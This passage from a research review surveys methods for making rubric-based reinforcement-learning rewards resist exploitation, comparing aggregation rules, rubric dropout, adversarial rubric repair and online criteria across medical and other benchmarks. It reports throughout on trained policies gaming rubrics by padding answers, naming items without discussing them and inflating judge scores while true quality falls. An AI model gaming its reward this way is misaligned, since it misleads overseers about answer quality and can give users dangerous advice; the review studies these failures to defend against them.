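Lv and colleagues trained two models with each of several rules for combining criterion scores, then averaged the models' scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. Hard gating used the same graph but removed all of a criterion's credit when a prerequisite failed. In another run, they kept the ordinary sum and wrote each condition into the text of the dependent criterion.

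| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Sum with conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the ordinary sum, probably because it discarded too much credit. When people had judged the condition satisfied, it kept only 23% of the dependent credit, while GEAR kept 65%. This gating applies to every link in the graph, so a single gate on one critical criterion might still work.

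The gain depends on which criteria are linked. The real graph raised the medical score from 56.7 to 62.9, while random links lowered it to 55.8. The adjustment takes about 4 milliseconds per answer. However, someone has to find the dependencies, and two annotators who checked 180 links judged about 8% invalid. They didn't measure how many real links were missing.

People also preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of the blind comparisons that weren't ties, but Lv and colleagues note that this measured how well answers seemed to fit the rubric, not whether they were factually correct. GEAR can't restore a criterion that the rubric omits. Rewriting the criteria and adding their scores with an ordinary sum achieved over half of GEAR's gain, so handling an instruction like "when you have called the ambulance, keep him seated" can depend partly on how the criteria are worded and partly on how their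 scores are combined.

### The ProRubric experiments

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect of aggregation most directly. Its method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, called protocol dimensions. The model rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves, ending with a failure clause. The training judge uses this description to decide whether the answer satisfies the whole group. The reward is the sum of the weights of the satisfied groups.

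One training prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria are grouped into four areas: emergency recognition, possible causes, expected medical tests, and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if, for example, it presents the situation as non-urgent. But as in the ten-criterion example, high scores elsewhere can still make up for this failure. The emergency group has 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward.

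The table extends the earlier comparison of Qwen3-4B before and after medical training to other rewards. The results are again averaged over three random seeds. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' criteria kept out of training, and coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
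| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

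Training with the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovers 8.9 of those points, and ProRubric recovers 10.8. Every policy in this table trained by reinforcement learning on a version of the rubric reward still scores far below the untrained model, so aggregation can't fully explain the loss. The results for the larger Qwen3-8B are similar, with 29.5 for the sum, 45.8 for ProRubric and 62.5 for the untrained model.

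Length doesn't explain the difference between the rules. Halving the response limit cut the average answer from 11,700 to 6,800 characters with almost no benefit, whereas ProRubric's answers were more appropriate at an average of 9,800 characters. Even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, though, so the experiment doesn't show that length is harmless.

Reweighting tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria tagged as critical and set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero. If the original weights were similar, the critical criteria would hold somewhat under 40% of the positive weight. A policy could still score well without meeting them, and the experiment doesn't show the effect of a much larger increase.

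A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model kept appropriateness at 49.3 even with the sum, but coverage rose only to 28.4. The researchers think the penalty preserved the model by stopping it from learning. Ordinary supervised training on good answers to prompts from the same collection raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the prompts don't cause the drop in appropriateness.

Other judges also rate the sum worst, but judges disagree on how good the alternatives are. GPT-5.6 Luna gave appropriateness scores of 14.4 for the sum, 22.4 for the grouped criteria and 20.3 for ProRubric, compared with 33.7 for the untrained model. When the two judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric to the untrained model, but Luna preferred the untrained model in 80% of the pairs with a clear winner.

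### What grouping changed

The paper's explanation is that adding up the scores lets the policy make up for a missed decision with easy points. To test this incentive before training, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how much each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
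| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for merely naming things, which supports the explanation. However, it didn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice, possibly because many of the groups had already failed and losing another criterion couldn't lower their score. Grouping seems to have helped mainly by reducing the reward for padding.

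There is also little evidence that the policy responded to the incentive in the formula. Groups that were one criterion short of complete became complete more often during training, but this also happened with the weighted sum.

A more serious problem is that the grouped run changed the judge's task as well as the formula, although the wording of the criteria stayed the same. With the sum, the judge gives a verdict on every criterion. With grouping, it reads several criteria together and gives one verdict, so no program calculates the AND from separate verdicts. The judge may be stricter when it considers criteria together, or it may give less attention to trivial ones.

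The other results suggest that the AND may not be essential. Giving each group partial credit worked as well as requiring everything, and so did scoring the whole checklist at once, as it had for Gunjal and colleagues. The researchers therefore don't claim that a strict AND is the better rule. None of the successful versions adds up scores that the judge gave to individual criteria separately. This resembles having the judge consider the parts before making an overall judgment, except that here the judge doesn't have to record its assessment of the parts first.

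The single-group version goes too far. It matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, and in about two-thirds of its groups of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward.

On a separate test with four general criteria, including relevance to the request and avoidance of repetition, training with the sum of the criterion scores lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The results differed in science, where grouping the original criteria or scoring the whole list at once recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Most of ProRubric's benefit in science came from its new descriptions and failure clauses.

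Science criteria often ask for a derivation, and a policy can't satisfy them just by naming it. In 195 of 300 science answers, naming an item left the reward unchanged. But the science rubrics were also shorter, averaging 7.5 criteria against 27 to 32 in the other subjects, and included negative weights. Four subjects aren't enough to tell which difference matters. ProRubric can also be a disadvantage when the goal is breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough coverage of the scientific literature, it scored 61.1, while the sum scored 62.9.

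### Bad aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the preference for the untrained model in rubric-free comparisons to failure modes the rubric leaves out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the medical version of this preference to summing the criterion scores. An additional experiment in the second paper suggests that both explanations are true. In that experiment, the researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

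| Reward | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion raised appropriateness under every rule, by 6.3 to 8.2 points, about as much as grouping did. Combining it with ProRubric gained 17.1 points over the original sum, slightly less than the two separate improvements added together. The best result is still 10 points below the untrained model.

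The new criterion had unusual advantages, since it required nearly the same thing as the physicians' test and carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. But the training judge applied it poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 52% of a sample of the judge's rejections of the untrained model's answers as unwarranted. Training with a more reliable judge might have made the criterion more effective. When Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to a sum, their policy's win rate without a rubric hardly improved on the original prompts, so adding one well-meant criterion doesn't reliably fill the gap.

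ProRubric doesn't test aggregation alone either, because its failure clauses add requirements. For example, a clause against delaying urgent care can cover something the original list left out. Lv and colleagues' rewritten criteria also mix aggregation with the content of the criteria, since their wording includes a rule about combining verdicts.

A check on stored verdicts could separate the two causes without further training. It would cover the pairs in which physicians prefer the untrained model's answer but the rubric favours the trained model's. If the trained model's answer meets every criterion that the untrained model's answer meets, none of the six rules can put the untrained model's answer ahead, because none lowers the reward for meeting an additional criterion. The fault must then lie in the criteria or the verdicts. If the untrained model's answer meets a criterion that the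 trained model's answer misses, a different rule might reverse the ranking. The share of pairs in this second group is an upper limit on the share of these rankings that better aggregation could correct.

To measure the effect on training, developers would need four runs, one for each combination of criteria (original or expanded) and aggregation method (sum or grouped AND). All four should calculate the reward from separate verdicts by the same judge, and physicians should compare the resulting answers without seeing the rubric. The AND should help even with the original criteria if aggregation is the main problem, and the expanded list should help even with the sum if missing criteria are. In a fifth run, the judge would read each group of criteria together but still give separate verdicts for a program to add up. This would show whether ProRubric's gains came from the AND or from having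 the judge consider related criteria together.

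## Changing the rubric to resist exploitation

A better aggregation rule can't supply a missing criterion or tighten a loosely worded one, so researchers have tried changing the rubric itself, before or during training. In all the experiments below, language models scored the trained policies' open-ended answers, and people helped only indirectly, for instance by writing criteria or reference labels. The results can therefore show that a second model also scores the new answers higher, but not that a doctor or a user would score them higher.

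### Hiding part of the rubric

In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell. They blame this partly on the rubric staying fixed. A trick that satisfies a generic criterion such as "well-organized" earns the same credit at every step, on every prompt that includes the criterion. Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step:

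$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

where $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ stays in and 0 if it drops out. At least three criteria always stay in. All 16 answers to a prompt face the same selection, since otherwise an answer could win by drawing easier criteria.

The invented rubric for the man whose father may be having a heart attack has six rows, so there are 20 ways to drop half of them. The right answer wins in the ten that keep the ambulance row, because that row's 5 points outweigh any two other rows, and the dangerous answer wins in the other ten. Training with the full rubric favours the dangerous answer every time, whereas with dropout it would favour each answer half the time. But the dangerous answer's average winning margin is larger, so an algorithm that used the raw margins would still favour it.

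Yang and colleagues show that dropping any share $f$ of the criteria multiplies an answer's average lead over its group by $1-f$, before the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Dropping criteria therefore doesn't change which answers lead on average, but it adds noise, most of all to an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The paper offers this as motivation for the method, not as an established explanation of why it works.

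They track two signs of exploitation. The proxy–gold gap is GPT-4o-mini's score minus Claude's score for the same answers. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credits and Claude rejects. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in per cent. All rows except the last are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Measure | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
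|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Proxy–gold gap | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaim fraction | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude's highest score during training | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |

Most of the exploitation remains with dropout, even in science, where Claude's score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. In medicine, a developer who stopped the ordinary run at its peak would get 31.2, better than the late average with dropout.

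The medical gains may also be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with half of the criteria dropped. The two runs had late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the policy trained on the full rubric, so the second run showed no gain. The science results are more convincing because dropping criteria raised scores at all three model sizes, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

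Rubrics often state one requirement several times. If two criteria duplicate each other and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the largest gain is over the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs, and the stronger run beat both Block Dropout runs.

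Neither Claude nor the test criteria played any part in training, so the evaluation is independent of the reward in both respects. Dropout also requires no further judge calls, because the judge already scores the whole rubric in one call and the method only leaves out some of the verdicts. But dropout adds no information, so if the rubric lacks a criterion against false reassurance, every selection from it will lack one too.

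### Comparing the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a theoretical argument about which errors in a reward matter most. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. Suppose that the rewards of the starting model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the tenth of answers with the highest rewards makes up 63% of what the policy writes, and the lower half makes up less than 1%. Misranking two bad answers therefore does little harm, but errors among the top answers affect most of the output.

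The theory assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality, so equally good answers always get the same score. Padding violates this assumption because it can raise an answer's score without improving the answer. The theory shows where a reward needs to be accurate, but it doesn't account for this common kind of error.

To improve accuracy among the best answers, Zhang and colleagues have GPT-4.1 write a rubric, use it to score answers from strong models, and take the two highest-scoring answers. GPT-4.1 then adds or rewrites criteria to capture the differences between them. The process can then be repeated with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. The table shows results in per cent for policies trained on the different rubrics.

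| Rubric | Health: wins against Qwen3-8B | Health: HealthBench | Finance: PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7 | 30.0 | 26.9 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 26.5 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Refined with four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4 | 35.1 | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 also decided the wins in the first column. Zhang and colleagues did this so that a difference in taste between two judges wouldn't be mistaken for a bad rubric, but the column therefore measures how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's own preferences. Experts wrote the criteria for HealthBench and PRBench, a benchmark of professional questions, so the smaller gains there are better evidence.

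The refined rubrics still have trouble distinguishing between strong answers. When both answers came from the capable Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and those refined with four varied pairs matched it 47.9% of the time. Ties counted as errors, so a rubric can score below 50%. In longer training runs, win rates and benchmark scores eventually fell even with the best rubrics, though much later than with the others.

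Comparing excellent answers may also be a poor way to find faults. Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes that GPT-4.1 made to the health rubrics and found that only 6.6% were new penalties or prohibitions. Comparing weaker answers produced these more often than comparing stronger ones did. Two excellent answers differ mostly in what they include, so the process will tend to add criteria that check whether something is present, like the one on imaging.

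The extra work comes before training. To build their best rubrics, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from strong models, and most of their training sets had 5,000 prompts.

### Searching for answers that fool the rubric

A more direct way to find gaps is to attack the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set of language-model agents. This is a different group from the one that developed Rubric Dropout. Each round of their method, RubricArmor, has four steps.

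1. An attacker reads the task and the rubric, then writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task.
2. A judge scores the answer. If it gets full marks, a second judge that can't see the rubric checks whether the alleged defect is real and serious.
3. A repair agent revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The first judge confirms that the answer no longer gets full marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria.

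The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris. The attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the location given for Paris.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers with known preferences. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, those refined by the *Chasing the Tail* method 74.0%, and those from RubricArmor 77.1%. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a flawed answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%, perhaps because some repairs addressed defects that no real answer would have. The average number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain doesn't come from longer rubrics.

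The preference labels are independent of the repair process, but choosing between two existing answers is an easier test for a rubric than withstanding a policy trained against it. The researchers therefore also trained three small policies on 2,000 ordinary user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every one that corrected for length or style. On HealthBench's hardest prompts, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 32.2, compared with 29.6 for rubrics written directly and 28.9 before training. GPT-4.1 judged these tests and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward, so the two may share errors. *Rubric Armor* itself calls this evidence on reward hacking indirect. The experiments didn't track whether the reward and a stronger judge's score diverged during training.

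RubricArmor also ignores any attack whose answer gets less than full marks. The dangerous answer in the father's case fails the ambulance criterion and scores 9 out of 14, so it triggers no repair. The method can find missing criteria and loose wording, but not cases where easy points make up for a serious failure.

A round that ends in a repair takes at least six model calls, so seven such rounds would take at least 42 calls for one prompt. The rounds stop early for more than half of the prompts, and developers can reuse the finished rubric throughout training.

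### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) bases new criteria on the policy's answers during training rather than on an attacker's guesses about what the policy will do. At each training step, the method pairs eight new answers with eight from either the starting model or the policy's previous version. The model o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria, and a further step merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to a prompt's rubric before the policy is updated.

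They justify the approach with a bound. Let $g_U$ be the average training update under the true reward and $g_R$ the update under the rubric. Then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\sum_{k \in I} |w_k|,$$

where $I$ contains the criteria missing from the rubric and the square root depends only on the policy. Adding a missing criterion shrinks the sum, so the worst possible error in the update gets smaller. However, the bound assumes that quality really is a weighted sum of criteria and that the judge applies them correctly. It also doesn't cover the harm from adding a criterion that shouldn't be there. Rezaei and colleagues describe the method as a step toward a smaller error, not a way to recover every criterion.

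The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on general requests. The online version here takes its comparison answers from the policy's previous version.

| Training reward | Held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Overall score from a judge | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
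| Human-written rubrics with fixed general criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written rubrics with online criteria | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The test is reasonably independent of training, because the held-out rubrics contain none of the added criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded answers against them, while GPT-4.1-mini was the default training judge. The online criteria improved every score, but the improvement on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 after correcting for length, so much of it probably comes from longer answers.

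Comparing answers can reveal faults that nobody listed beforehand. One new criterion requires answers to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration", which describes the padded medical answers that other researchers found after rubric training. But a comparison can't reveal a fault that both answers share. The instructions also require o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two answers, not its own knowledge. If both answers attribute the symptoms to a muscle strain and neither mentions an ambulance, o3-mini has no grounds for adding the ambulance criterion.

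This method requires model calls throughout training. Three passes through 1,500 general prompts, with eight comparisons each, require 36,000 calls to o3-mini, in addition to generating the comparison answers and merging duplicates. *DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, to train a research assistant that searches the web and is instructed to cite a source for every non-trivial claim.

### Rewriting criteria during training

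Fan and Yoon found that GPT-4o-mini usually still credited a criterion after they had deleted the content it required. They designed MetaRubric, which changes both the rubric and the scoring, to prevent this. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer receives the lowest of the three scores. Advice to see a doctor next week should therefore earn nothing on the ambulance criterion, even if the judge is too generous about whether it satisfies the requirement. However, the same judge gives all three scores and may make the same mistake in each.

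After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. A model also proposes clearer wording, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it brings the verdicts closer to a reference panel's on held-out answers and passes a second check that the meaning hasn't changed. These conditions guard against rewriting the rubric to suit whatever the policy already does, but they also prevent MetaRubric from adding a requirement the original rubric lacked.

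The table shows accuracy scores on HealthBench's hardest prompts for Qwen3-4B, as judged by GPT-5.5.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| Ordinary algorithm (GRPO), fixed rubric | 10.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of that algorithm | 13.3 |
| MetaRubric | 13.0 |
| MetaRubric with criteria and weights frozen | 9.9 |
| MetaRubric's final rubric, used from the start | 9.0 |

MetaRubric did better than ordinary training, but so did Dr. GRPO, which changes the training algorithm. On PubMedQA, a test with yes, no or maybe answers that can be scored without a judge, MetaRubric scored 78.4%, Dr. GRPO 76.6% and ordinary training 72.4%. These are single runs, so the small differences between MetaRubric and Dr. GRPO may be due to chance.

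The last two rows are harder to explain. Freezing the rubric removed the whole advantage over ordinary training, which suggests that the updates matter. Yet the final rubric was no better than the original when a new policy trained on it from the start. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of updates helps because each one addresses the policy's errors at the time. If so, the benefit comes more from adapting the rubric during training than from gradually making it more complete.

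By the end of training, MetaRubric had revised 45% of the physicians' criteria in HealthBench. Only models checked whether the revisions preserved the criteria's medical meaning. Fan and Yoon don't report how much computation the method takes overall, but it adds a modified copy of each training prompt, extra scores for every criterion and repeated validation.

### Penalties for known faults

Developers can also give every rubric the same criteria that penalize known tricks. According to Yang and colleagues, the training method in *AdvancedIF* appends a fixed set of these negative criteria. Developers only need to write them once for many prompts, and the judge can check them along with the rest.

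The fixed general criteria in Rezaei and colleagues' table come from the checklist study. Adding them to the human-written rubrics lowered scores on held-out rubrics and AlpacaEval but raised scores on length-corrected AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. One would expect this pattern if the general criteria discouraged padding. The change would have looked like a failure if it had been evaluated only with rubrics.

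The same table shows why evaluations should correct for length. Training on human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval score from 30.0 to 46.4, but the length-corrected score didn't improve. Correcting the test score only reveals padding, while a length penalty in the reward also discourages it. Suppose the dangerous answer in the father's case has 900 characters, the right one has 150, and the reward falls by 0.02 per 100 characters. The dangerous answer's reward drops from 0.64 to 0.46 and the right answer's from 0.50 to 0.47, so the right answer now scores slightly higher.

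If the length penalty is too low, padding still raises the score, and if it is too high, the policy will leave out warnings that a patient needs. A short answer that wrongly blames a muscle strain would also lose almost no points, because the penalty depends on length, not harm.

### Faults that nobody has listed

Rezaei and colleagues argue that rubrics written in advance can't realistically cover every undesirable pattern. Sadler made a similar point about marking schemes. If this is right, any fixed list of penalties will always be incomplete, and so will any list of defects that an attacker finds before training.

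Updating the rubric partly answers the objection, because developers no longer have to foresee every fault, as long as they notice each one soon after it appears. ETS took the same approach with its essay-scoring software. But the policy may have earned rewards for a fault many times before anyone adds a criterion against it, and a slow change is especially easy to miss. If each version of the policy writes slightly longer answers than the last, comparing neighbouring versions will show almost no difference. Comparing each version with the starting model should reveal more, although Rezaei and colleagues found similar results with both comparisons.

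These methods also rely on a language model to recognize the difference as a fault, and that model may favour the same confident tone as the training judge. Even a well-chosen criterion may do little if the judge applies it badly, as happened when other researchers added general criteria against unnecessary text and false claims.

A developer could test these methods directly with planted preferences, which Wang and colleagues used to study reward hacking. The developer would give the training judge a secret preference for answers that praise themselves, then let one of the methods update the rubric without knowing about it. Since the developer can see when self-praise starts to spread, they could measure how long the method takes to add a criterion against it and check whether the policy then stops praising its own answers.
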